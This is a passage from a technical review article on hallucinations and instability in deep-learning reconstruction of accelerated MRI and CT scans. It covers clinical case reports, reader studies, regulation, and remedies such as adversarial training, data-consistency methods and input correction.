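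The University of Bern's University Institute of Diagnostic and Interventional Neuroradiology, which ran the study, still uses image acceleration in its routine work. It concludes that the tool maintains image quality and the visibility of lesions, but recommends using it selectively, with particular caution when looking for the cause of epilepsy or when doctors suspect disease in the brainstem. Both tasks depend on fine anatomical detail in the regions that the accelerated scans showed less clearly.

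A single case from the same hospital shows a false finding in a hip joint. In *Deep Learning Reconstruction of Accelerated MRI*, Bosbach, Merdes and colleagues (2024) describe a 30-year-old man with pain in his right hip. They injected contrast agent into the joint, pulled the joint slightly apart with an 18 kg weight, and scanned it both conventionally and with Deep Resolve Boost.

| | Conventional scan | Accelerated scan |
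|---|---|---|
| Scan time | 3 min 3 s | 2 min 3 s |
| Parallel-imaging acceleration factor | 2 | 3 |
| Repeats averaged | 2 | 1 |
| Pixel size as recorded | 0.44 × 0.63 mm | 0.24 × 0.27 mm |
| Cartilage | Intact | Delamination and a diffuse defect |

Delamination means the cartilage has separated from the bone or split into layers. The false finding appeared in at least 11 consecutive 2 mm slices, so it extended through about 2 cm of the joint.

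The accelerated scan was only one minute shorter, but the network had to remove much more noise than it would have at the conventional resolution. The pixels had less than a quarter of the conventional area, so each contained less than a quarter as much signal, and the scanner did not repeat the measurement to average out the noise.

Bosbach and colleagues treat the conventional image as correct. That is reasonable for a healthy young joint, but the conventional image was coarser, and they do not report an examination inside the joint that could confirm it. The two scans of the same hip disagree seriously, and the network is the most likely cause but not the only possible one.

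In another case from Haller and colleagues, an accelerated scan of the lower spine showed an uneven signal inside the sac around the nerves, which might have suggested a tumour. A conventional scan several days later was normal. They suggest that the shorter scan had changed how moving spinal fluid appeared, or had left the fluid too little time to recover its signal. In either case, the scan settings would have caused the false tumour, and a different reconstruction network would not have removed it.

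Haller and colleagues conclude in their review that hallucinations are probably rare at recommended speeds and had not been reported with commercial tools under recommended protocols. The hip case, which used an acceleration factor of three, had appeared more than a year earlier, so their conclusion holds only if that protocol was not recommended. Their own images of vanishing metastases also came from a commercial tool, and they count the removal of real lesions as hallucination.

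### What the reader studies measure

In the 2020 fastMRI challenge, teams reconstructed images from k-space data with many lines removed, and the organisers had the images from the complete data for comparison. Iagaru and colleagues note that even some of the highest-ranked entries contained hallucinations.

Studies of clinical scans have often favoured neural reconstruction. *Deep Learning HASTE for Upper Abdominal MRI* compared two scans of each of 166 patients, one with a conventional fast sequence and one with a faster version that a network reconstructed. Three readers found better overall quality, fewer artefacts and clearer anatomy in the network's images. The brain scans showed the opposite result for artefacts, which suggests that the effect of such tools depends heavily on the sequence and the part of the body.

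The abdominal study, like the brain study, compared two different recordings. The breast MRI study *Deep Learning-Based Image Quality Enhancement Combining Denoising and Super-Resolution* avoided this problem by reconstructing the same raw data with and without the network. The network reduced noise and made structures more conspicuous, although the measured contrast barely changed. The paper attributes the improvement to sharper boundaries and lower noise. Sharper boundaries are an advantage if they are real, but sharpening would also make a false boundary more convincing.

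In *Quantification of edge-enhancing effects using accelerated deep learning reconstructed orbital MRI sequences*, two readers generally found scans of the eye sockets sharper when a neural network reconstructed them. They disagreed about whether the network showed the internal structure of tissue better; on scans with contrast agent, one preferred its images and the other scored them lower. The network did not change the readers' confidence in detecting abnormalities on either type of scan, so the sharper images were not clearly more useful for diagnosis.

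Two studies from the University of Tokyo looked at small lesions directly, so they are more relevant to thin and faint findings. *Super-resolution deep learning reconstruction improves brain MRI quality and detection of metastases* (Asari, Yasaka and colleagues, 2025) covers 47 patients and three readers. *Super-Resolution Deep Learning Reconstruction for T2\*-Weighted Images* (2025), from the same group, covers the detection of microbleeds, tiny deposits left by old bleeding, in 69 patients. Both papers report better detection with a network that also increases resolution than with another network, but they do not show how either network would perform against a conventional reconstruction. The microbleed study used a separate type of scan as its reference, which is a good way to tell a real lesion from an invented one.

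Even generally positive reports differ on artefacts. A page sponsored by GE Healthcare on the trade news site AuntMinnieEurope describes how four radiologists compared scans from 2023 with network-reconstructed scans from 2025. They found the newer scans sharper and less noisy, with no significant difference in artefacts or diagnostic suitability. The same page shows a healthy volunteer's accelerated spinal cord images, which severe artefacts made useless for diagnosis. In *Deep learning-based reconstruction for three-dimensional volumetric brain MRI*, images of one of three example patients had much worse grain throughout the white matter with a network at fourfold acceleration than with a conventional method at twofold. Both problems are easy to see, so they are less likely to cause a wrong diagnosis than a realistic false lesion is.

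The main weakness of this evidence is that few studies looked for small errors. Haller and colleagues asked manufacturers for published studies of their products and received 93, covering more than 12,000 patients. Of these studies, 94 per cent assessed how the images looked, and 90 per cent measured signal or contrast against noise in large regions. Only 29 per cent clearly included a dedicated analysis of small lesions, and for another 40 per cent it was unclear whether they did.

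The proportion was much higher for tools that work on finished images from any manufacturer's scanner, the commercial form of learned post-processing, where nine of the 11 studies analysed small lesions. The collection may still be too favourable, because manufacturers chose what to send. One review author runs a company called AI Medical, and another owns stock or options in Subtle Medical, which makes image-enhancement software.

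A measurement in a large region can improve while the diagnosis gets worse. The review shows a brain scan that an experimental, non-commercial network had upscaled beyond its real resolution. The boundary between grey and white matter looked clearer, and the signal-to-noise ratio may have risen. But the network had added a false lesion in the left frontal lobe, enlarged one small fluid-filled space around a vessel and erased another next to it. The European Society of Radiology's *Complexities of deep learning-based undersampled MR image reconstruction* similarly warns that evaluators can mistake perceived image quality for diagnostic value.

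Small studies also cannot rule out rare errors. If researchers checked 166 patients carefully and found no false lesions, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.8 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. At a hospital that performs 10,000 such scans a year, that rate would mean false lesions in about 180 patients.

### Safeguards in use

The most practical safeguard is to compare a suspicious structure with other images from the same examination. Haller and colleagues advise radiologists to check whether it has a plausible anatomical shape and whether it appears on neighbouring slices and in other types of scan. Other sequences showed that the temporal-lobe lesions were false. Checking neighbouring slices would not have exposed the false cartilage damage in the hip, because it continued from one slice to the next.

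The check works best against false details that come from noise, because separate sequences have independent noise. It is less reliable if both sequences skip the same part of k-space and similarly trained networks reconstruct them. A detail that neither scan measured, such as the pineal cyst in the experiment by Iagaru and colleagues, could then be missing from both images. Radiologists are also unlikely to check a region that looks normal, so the check is better at catching invented findings than missing ones.

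Keeping the unprocessed image helps too. With post-processing tools, the radiologist can usually compare the network's input with its output and treat a structure that appears only in the output with suspicion. But the input is a fast, noisy scan, so a faint real lesion may be as hard to see there as a false one. Tools built into the scanner may not show the input at all. In both cases, the radiologist lacks the longer conventional scan that the fast one replaced.

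A hospital can run that longer scan for selected patients, as the Bern team did for its comparison, but running it for everyone would cancel the time saved. The longer scan makes more sense when a small finding would lead directly to surgery, or when a hospital is testing a new protocol. Some manufacturers let customers try several noise-removal strengths during a trial period, and the best setting can differ between sequences and body parts.

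Limiting acceleration reduces the risk but does not remove it. Haller and colleagues consider hallucinations unlikely to be a problem at the usual two- to fourfold speeds, but say this hypothesis still needs a proper test. They also show a commercial brain scan, shortened from 3 minutes 38 seconds to 45 seconds, in which several small white-matter lesions were less noticeable. As the hip case illustrates, the acceleration factor does not capture everything that makes a scan harder to reconstruct, since finer pixels and fewer repeats also leave the network with more to fill in.

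Problems that occur once in several hundred patients will mostly emerge after a tool is in use. The Bern institute, which uses 12 algorithms with European approval to support clinical decisions, calls monitoring after introduction a cornerstone of its approach. Bosbach and colleagues suggest that a person or one or two independent AI tools could review the reconstructions. An independent tool would help only if it did not make the same mistakes, which is doubtful if it was trained on similar images.

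### Approval and responsibility

Most AI-accelerated MRI sequences are class II devices in the United States, the FDA's middle risk category, and class IIa in Europe. Many reach the American market through the 510(k) procedure, in which a manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. GE HealthCare, for example, received 510(k) clearance for two-dimensional imaging with Sonic DL, its deep learning reconstruction technology, according to Imaging Technology News' *GE HealthCare Announces FDA Clearance of Sonic DL for 2D Imaging* (2026).

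Substantial equivalence is a comparison with an earlier product, so a hospital cannot tell from a clearance alone how often a network adds false small structures or removes real ones. FDA scientists have studied the problem closely, but the paper by Granstedt and colleagues is research and sets no requirements for manufacturers.

Rules on image quality are also uneven. In the United States, the American College of Radiology's accreditation programme sets requirements for outpatient MRI. According to Haller and colleagues, many other countries have no clear rules on how good images must be for a given medical question or how many artefacts are acceptable. In 2024, Bosbach and colleagues noted that no standards yet existed for documenting what neural reconstruction tools contain or where they stop being reliable, and called for access to the training data of one such tool, Deep Resolve Boost.

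A radiologist can look at a conventional scan and disagree with AI software that marks a suspected tumour on it, but there is usually no conventional version to consult when AI has produced the scan itself. Haller and colleagues infer from the device classification that the radiologist may still be responsible for evaluating the tool, although nobody has made clear how to do that without conventional images.

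## What reduces the effect, and at what cost

Developers can make a reconstruction network less sensitive by changing how they train, build or run it. Most remedies reduce how much the network magnifies small changes in the readings. This has an unavoidable drawback, because the trade-off theorems show that a method that ignores small changes in the readings also misses some of the details that appear only as such changes.

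### Adding noise during training

The easiest remedy, called jittering, is to add fresh random noise to the readings each time a training example is used, while keeping the clean image as the target. This trains the network to treat small differences in the readings as noise. In the linear model of the faint line, doubling the noise in the initial images used for training, from 0.05 to 0.1, lowers the best multiplier for the line from 3 to about 2.3. A chance pattern then produces a fainter false line, but a real vessel is fainter too, appearing at 69 per cent of its true brightness instead of 90.

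Genzel and colleagues trained two copies of an unrolled network on handwritten digits, one with added noise and one without. Under worst-case perturbations, the error of the copy trained without noise rose sharply once the perturbation reached about 15 per cent of the norm of the data. They also trained two such copies of the post-processing U-Net on CT images of ellipses. The copy trained without noise intensified distortions that were almost too faint to see in the filtered back-projection, and the copy trained with noise did clearly better. This is direct evidence that training with noise helps learned post-processing, but it comes from example images rather than average errors.

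How much noise to add depends on the perturbations that the network has to withstand. Krainovic, Soltanolkotabi and Heckel (2023), in *Learning Provably Robust Estimators for Inverse Problems via Jittering*, worked this out exactly for a simple denoising problem. Every clean image is a mixture of a limited number of known patterns, and the method must be linear. The best method under worst-case perturbations keeps only those patterns and multiplies them by a factor α. If the image has an average energy (squared length) of 1, and v is the energy of the ordinary noise within those patterns,

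α = (1 − ε√v / √(1 + v − ε²)) / (1 + v)

Krainovic and colleagues proved that, in this problem, jittering (training with random noise) of the right strength gives the same α as training on worst-case perturbations. For v = 0.04 and a budget of ε = 0.3, either method lowers α from 0.96 to 0.90. This reduces the worst-case squared error by only about 4 per cent and raises the squared error without a perturbation by about 9 per cent. The gain is small because a denoiser of this kind never magnifies a perturbation.

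Krainovic and colleagues compared jittering with training on worst-case perturbations, using U-Nets that denoise photographs, deblur them, or post-process knee MRI scans taken four times faster than normal. For MRI, they perturbed the k-space data by up to about 17 per cent of its norm. In denoising, jittering made the networks as robust as worst-case training did and gave lower errors on clean data. In the harder problems of deblurring and MRI, jittering made the networks much more robust, but worst-case training made them more robust still.

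Jittering, which adds noise to the training inputs, took about as long as ordinary training but produced smoother images, particularly when the noise was strong enough to protect against large perturbations. The researchers also had to search for the best noise level separately for each task. A developer who doesn't know how large the perturbations will be in a hospital can therefore easily add too little noise, or so much that fine detail disappears.

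Training with added noise does not reliably prevent false detail either. The CT networks that Gandikota and colleagues tested were trained on noisy measurements and were still less robust than TV. A theorem by Iagaru and colleagues shows that even a very stable network can hallucinate. Adding noise in training gives the network no information about details that the scan did not record. The smoothing caused by jittering partly helps, because a blurred patch is not a realistic false detail, but the blur can also hide a real cyst.

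### Training against the worst case

Adversarial training uses the most harmful perturbation the developer can find, instead of random noise. Raj and colleagues wrote it as a min-max problem. For a reconstruction method f, training adjusts the network to minimize the average over the training images of

max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of [ ‖f(Ax) − x‖² + λ‖f(Ax + δ) − x‖² ]

The first term keeps the network accurate on clean data, the second penalizes the worst error that a perturbation δ within the budget can cause, and λ sets the balance between them. Every training step includes a search for that δ. If each search takes ten steps, training takes roughly ten times as long.

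To save time, Raj and colleagues trained a second network to produce a harmful perturbation directly from the readings. The two networks train together, with the second learning to increase the reconstruction error and the reconstruction network learning to reduce it. The first rounds used only the loss on unperturbed readings, because perturbations aimed at a network that has barely started training are close to random and make the training diverge.

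They also worked out the effect of adversarial training on a method that is a single matrix. Suppose the images average to zero and their pixels vary independently with variance 1. Suppose also that all the training images share one perturbation, a simplification that makes the problem easier to solve. If the scanner measures pattern i with strength Sᵢ and the method multiplies it by qᵢ, training minimizes

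(1 + λ) Σ(Sᵢqᵢ − 1)² + λε² · (largest q)²

The first part is smallest when the method exactly undoes the scanner, with qᵢ = 1/Sᵢ. The second part depends only on the largest gain, because the worst perturbation puts its whole budget into the pattern with that gain. The best solution therefore lowers the highest gains to a common cap and leaves the rest alone:

cap = ΣSᵢ / (ΣSᵢ² + ε²λ/(1 + λ))

The sums run over the capped patterns only. This is the filter on singular values that the paper describes.

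For the scanner that records one pixel in full and the other at one hundredth of its strength, the exact formula multiplies the weak reading by 100. Adversarial training with λ = 1 and ε = 0.1 lowers this gain to 1.96, so an error of 0.1 in that reading changes the image by about 0.2 instead of 10. But the second pixel then appears at 2 per cent of its true value. With ε = 0.01, the gain is 67 and the pixel appears at two thirds of its true value. A larger budget ε therefore reduces the effect of errors more but loses more weakly measured detail.

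The same example helps explain why jittering falls slightly short in MRI. Adding random noise with a variance of 0.005 to each reading would also lower the second pixel's gain to 1.96, but it would shrink the first pixel, which needed no protection, by half a per cent. Krainovic and colleagues found that, in their linear model, jittering is optimal if the scanner measures all patterns equally strongly and is typically slightly suboptimal otherwise.

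Raj and colleagues then tested full networks on digits and faces. Adversarial training gave lower worst-case errors than ordinary training at every perturbation size tested. When the scanner measured all patterns about equally well, the advantage was roughly constant, and adversarial training also reduced the error on clean data. When the scanner measured the strongest pattern eight or nine times as strongly as the weakest, the two training methods did about equally well on clean data, and the advantage grew with the perturbation.

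The low-dose CT experiments used FBPConvNet, a post-processing network, to correct images from 143 angles. There were 884 clinical images for training and validation and 221 for testing. The search for perturbations worked backwards through both the network and filtered back-projection. Under attack, the normally trained network produced streaks and other artefacts that were typically absent after adversarial training. The paper shows this in pictures but gives no error figures for CT, so the size of the improvement and any loss of faint detail are unclear.

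*Training-Free Adversarial Robustness in Computational MRI* (Saberi, Zhang and Akçakaya, 2025) reports results for adversarial training of MoDL, an unrolled network, on scans taken four times faster than normal. Under attack, the network reached 34.0 dB on both knees and brains, a typical error of about 2 per cent of the intensity range. The images were somewhat blurred, and artefacts returned when the perturbation was twice as large as in training. Adversarial training therefore protects best against perturbations of the size and kind that the developer anticipated.

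*On the Robustness of deep learning-based MRI Reconstruction to image transformations* (2022) reports that MRI networks are also vulnerable to tiny spatial transformations of the input, such as rotations. Adding these to adversarial training reportedly gave better results than using perturbations alone.

### Training on details that a network loses

Lowering the gain makes a missed finding more likely, and some researchers have instead used adversarial training to reduce missed findings. Cheng, Calivá and colleagues described in 2020 the "false negative problem" of MRI networks, in which small features disappear from the image. In *Adversarial Robust Training of Deep Learning MRI Reconstruction Models*, Calivá, Cheng and colleagues searched for small synthetic features that a trained network reconstructed poorly, then trained the network to reconstruct them.

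In the method of Calivá and colleagues, the perturbation is part of the patient's anatomy, so the target image contains it too. The network is trained to show the perturbation, whereas Raj and colleagues train a network to give the same image when the data change slightly. Calivá and colleagues also tested their method on knee lesions that a radiologist had marked, and report a lower rate of missed features.

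The network may then also strengthen noise that leaves a similar trace, so a fair test would count both false and missed findings. Training also cannot make visible a feature that lies entirely in the null space.

### Keeping the image consistent with the data

Plain post-processing can change parts of the image that the scanner measured. A null-space network prevents this by discarding every part of the correction that would affect the data:

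x̂ = A⁺y + (I − A⁺A) N(A⁺y)

A⁺ is the pseudoinverse, I leaves an image unchanged, and I − A⁺A keeps only the part of an image that the scanner cannot measure. In the earlier two-pixel example, the two-step method would return (2.5, 5.5) instead of (3, 6). *Stabilizing Deep Tomographic Reconstruction* describes an earlier analysis of such a method, whose convergence proof relies on a limit on the network's Lipschitz constant.

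This design also preserves the noise in the readings. The initial image A⁺y contains that noise, and the network can't remove it because its correction must leave the predicted data unchanged. The method therefore suits a clean scan with missing data better than a low-dose CT scan, in which every reading is noisy. A developer can instead require agreement only to within the noise level, but then the network can again make small changes to the measured part of the image.

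One can also add a consistency step to an existing network. *Overcoming Measurement Inconsistency in Deep Learning for Linear Inverse Problems* (2020) did this for two MRI networks, MoDL and CRNN, by running a further optimization on their outputs. The images then fitted the data better and became more accurate. The gains were much smaller for CRNN, probably because its images already fitted the data better than MoDL's.

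Consistency with the readings doesn't by itself make a network stable. Suppose each reading is the sum of two pixels, and a null-space network returns (3, 5) for a reading of 8 and (5.05, 3.05) for a reading of 8.1. Both images fit their readings exactly, but a change of 0.1 in the reading changes the image by 2.8. A consistency step fixes only the sum of the pixels, so it has no effect on how abruptly the network changes their difference. In chest CT, learned primal-dual was the least stable of the tested methods even though it uses the readings at every step.

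If two images both fit the measured data, data consistency cannot determine which one is right for the patient, because the difference between them comes only from the network's training.

### ACID

ACID combines a data check with a classical assumption about images. Its name stands for Analytic Compressed Iterative Deep. *Stabilizing Deep Tomographic Reconstruction* proposes it as a way to stabilize an existing network without changing the network itself. It works as follows:

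1. The network reconstructs an image from the readings.
2. A classical step simplifies the image, for example by reducing its total variation.
3. The forward operator calculates the readings that this image would produce, and the computer subtracts them from the real ones.
4. The network reconstructs an image from the difference. The computer adds it to the current image and returns to the second step.

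The process relies on the network's error always being smaller than the image it is reconstructing. If the error is half the size of the image, each round halves the error that can be detected from the readings, and ten rounds reduce it to about 0.1 per cent of the original. The paper assumes that the error in the null space is small because a well-designed and well-trained network will recover that part of the image. This assumption can fail, as it did when the U-Net left out the cyst in the experiment by Iagaru and colleagues.

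The researchers tested ACID with Ell-50 for CT and DAGAN for MRI, two networks that Antun and colleagues had also examined. They inserted text and other shapes into the images. The networks on their own blurred or lost the text, while ACID kept it readable. The text affects the measurements, so the third step can detect that it is missing from the image. A detail that did not affect the measurements would leave no difference to correct.

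In four further images, two from CT and two from MRI, the researchers combined such changes with adversarial perturbations. ACID's reconstructions had higher PSNR and SSIM than those from either the network or the classical method. Four images are too few to establish how reliable ACID is, and perturbations that target only the network test it less severely than ones that target the whole procedure.

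The researchers also attacked ACID and concluded that it was resilient. But an iterative method is difficult to attack well, because the search has to work backwards through many rounds of the network and the classical step. Their attack may therefore have missed a harmful perturbation.

ACID takes more computing time than a single pass through a network because every round repeats the whole sequence. The classical step also relies on its own assumptions. The paper acknowledges that minimizing total variation too strongly can introduce a tumour-like structure or remove abnormal vessels, as earlier researchers showed with specially designed examples.

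### Limiting the gain by design

A limit on the network's Lipschitz constant bounds how much any perturbation can change the output, including perturbations that no search has found. The simplest way to impose one is to limit the gain of each layer, because the gains of successive layers multiply. Twenty layers with a gain of at most 1 have a combined gain of at most 1, while twenty layers with a gain of up to 1.1 could reach 6.7. If the network adds its correction to the initial image, the limit for the whole network is 1 plus the limit for the correction.

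Raj and colleagues compared adversarial training with Parseval networks, whose training encourages every layer to have a gain of at most 1. The adversarially trained networks had lower worst-case errors on digits and faces. But training penalized the Parseval networks only mildly for exceeding this limit, so the result is weak evidence about networks that cannot exceed it. A strict limit of 1 might also be too low for accurate reconstruction, since restoring a weakly measured pattern requires a gain above 1.

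Regularized post-processing limits how much the whole method, from readings to image, can magnify a change. It computes the initial image with a stable formula, such as Tikhonov regularization, instead of the usual one, and then applies a network with a limited Lipschitz constant. With λ = 0.02, the Tikhonov image changes by at most 2.5 times as much as the readings. If the network's Lipschitz constant is at most 2, the complete method magnifies a change at most fivefold.

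Limiting the network's magnification also loses faint detail. In the earlier example, Tikhonov regularization with this λ kept a fifth of a weakly measured pattern's strength. If two patients differ only in that pattern, their initial images differ by a fifth as much as the patients do, and the limit keeps the difference between the final images to at most two fifths. A looser limit preserves more detail but allows more magnification.

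No such limit prevents hallucination. Even a network that returned the same healthy brain for every patient would have a Lipschitz constant of zero.

### Correcting the readings without retraining

Saberi and colleagues (ICML 2026) leave the trained network unchanged and correct its input. Their method relies on the final step of many unrolled networks, which fits the image to the measured data. Because of this step, a small perturbation changes the output very little at the k-space positions the scanner measured. They prove a bound on that change, so any large error must lie mostly at the unmeasured positions.

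To expose the error, the computer simulates new scans of the reconstructed image that record some of the positions the real scan skipped. For a scan four times faster than normal, it shifts the regular pattern of k-space lines by one, two and three places and keeps the central lines. It then uses the same network to reconstruct an image from each simulated scan, and calculates from that image the values expected at the positions the real scanner measured. If the first reconstruction was good, these values should match the real data. If they don't match, the computer adjusts the input slightly to reduce the mismatch and repeats the cycle, keeping the total adjustment within a set limit.

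The table shows the PSNR under attack. Another defence, SMUG, averages the output of each learned step over several noisy copies of its input.

| Defence | Knee | Brain |
|---|---|---|
| SMUG | 28.22 dB | 29.67 dB |
| Adversarial training | 33.99 dB | 34.03 dB |
| Correction of the input | 35.14 dB | 36.41 dB |
| Correction and adversarial training | 36.57 dB | 35.63 dB |

Correcting the input worked better than either trained defence. Combining it with adversarial training helped on knee images, but on brain images correction gave better results with the original network.

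To test the defence against an attacker who knows how it works, Saberi and colleagues built the correction into the search for a perturbation. The simulated attacker plans for a certain number of correction steps and looks for a perturbation that damages the image and leaves a large mismatch after those steps. They tested this on 75 knee images:

| Correction steps the attacker planned for | No defence | Correction stopped after that many steps | Correction run until it settled |
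|---|---|---|---|
| None (unaware of the defence) | 16.16 dB | – | 34.69 dB |
| 10 | 19.23 dB | 29.47 dB | 34.34 dB |
| 25 | 19.32 dB | 32.79 dB | 34.16 dB |
| 50 | 19.96 dB | 33.39 dB | 34.14 dB |
| 100 | 21.02 dB | 33.78 dB | 34.01 dB |

Without a defence, the ordinary attack caused a typical error of about 16 per cent of the range, and the correction reduced this to 1.8 per cent. An informed attacker lowered the PSNR by at most another 0.68 dB, a relative increase in error of about 8 per cent. This is strong evidence that the correction works against the attack tested. The PSNR loss was still growing slightly as the attacker planned for more steps, so 0.68 dB may not be the limit. The second column of results also shows that a hospital should not stop the correction early to save time.

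This attack searches for damage that the correction cannot repair. A different attack might search for a false image that produces little mismatch, which the correction would leave in place. This could also happen without an attacker, as the missing cyst suggests. If the network reconstructs the brain without the cyst, simulated scans of that brain will also lack it, and the network will probably reconstruct the same cyst-free brain from each of them. The cyst leaves almost no trace in the real data, so the predictions will match. The correction can therefore make a network more stable without removing a hallucination that fits the scan.

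Saberi and colleagues also tested a more realistic source of error, electrical spikes from unstable power or poor room shielding. These spikes can corrupt individual k-space readings, and strong ones produce a visible pattern of stripes called a herringbone artefact. A few weak spikes caused severe artefacts in the network's image. The correction removed these effectively and reached 33.2 dB. It works without advance information about the size or type of the perturbation, because it can start with a large budget and reduce it gradually.

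The correction's main drawback is the computing time and memory it needs. Reconstruction took 6.78 minutes and 21.3 gigabytes of memory with the correction, compared with 0.04 minutes and 0.7 gigabytes for the adversarially trained network. Saberi and colleagues argue that their method is more efficient overall because adversarial training takes about 1,200 minutes. On these figures, however, the correction's extra reconstruction time exceeds the training time after about 180 reconstructions, a number that a busy hospital would soon reach. Retraining the network for new kinds of perturbation would raise that number.

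The correction was tested on five types of unrolled MRI network, but not on plain post-processing networks. Without a final data-fitting step, a post-processing network can spread its errors over both measured and unmeasured positions, so the argument behind the method no longer holds in the same form. A developer would have to test whether the mismatch still guides the correction to a good image.

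### The remedies compared

None of the remedies fully addresses both instability and hallucination.

| Remedy | What it limits | Measured gain | Cost | What it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise in training | Average error under noise of the chosen strength | Avoided the sharp rise in error near 15% worst-case noise on digits | Smoother images; little extra training time | Instability |
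| Adversarial training | Worst errors found within the training budget | About 34 dB on attacked MRI scans; fewer streaks in CT, without error figures | Some blur; training takes several times longer | Instability |
| Training on lost features | Error on small features that the network misses | Lower rate of missed features in knee MRI | May also strengthen false traces | Missed findings that leave a trace in the data |
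| Null-space network or consistency step | Mismatch with the measured data | More accurate MRI images, mainly from the less consistent network | Strict versions keep the noise in the readings | Hallucinations that the data contradict |
| ACID | Mismatch with the data and complexity of the image | Best PSNR and SSIM in four attacked images | Repeated reconstruction; errors from the classical step | Instability, and hallucinations that the data contradict |
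| Lipschitz limit, with or without a regularized initial image | Magnification of every possible perturbation | A mild version was less robust than adversarial training on digits and faces | Loss of weakly measured detail | Instability |
| Correction of the input | Mismatch between the data and repeated reconstructions | From 16.2 to 34.7 dB on attacked knees | 6.78 minutes instead of 0.04, and about 30 times the memory | Instability |
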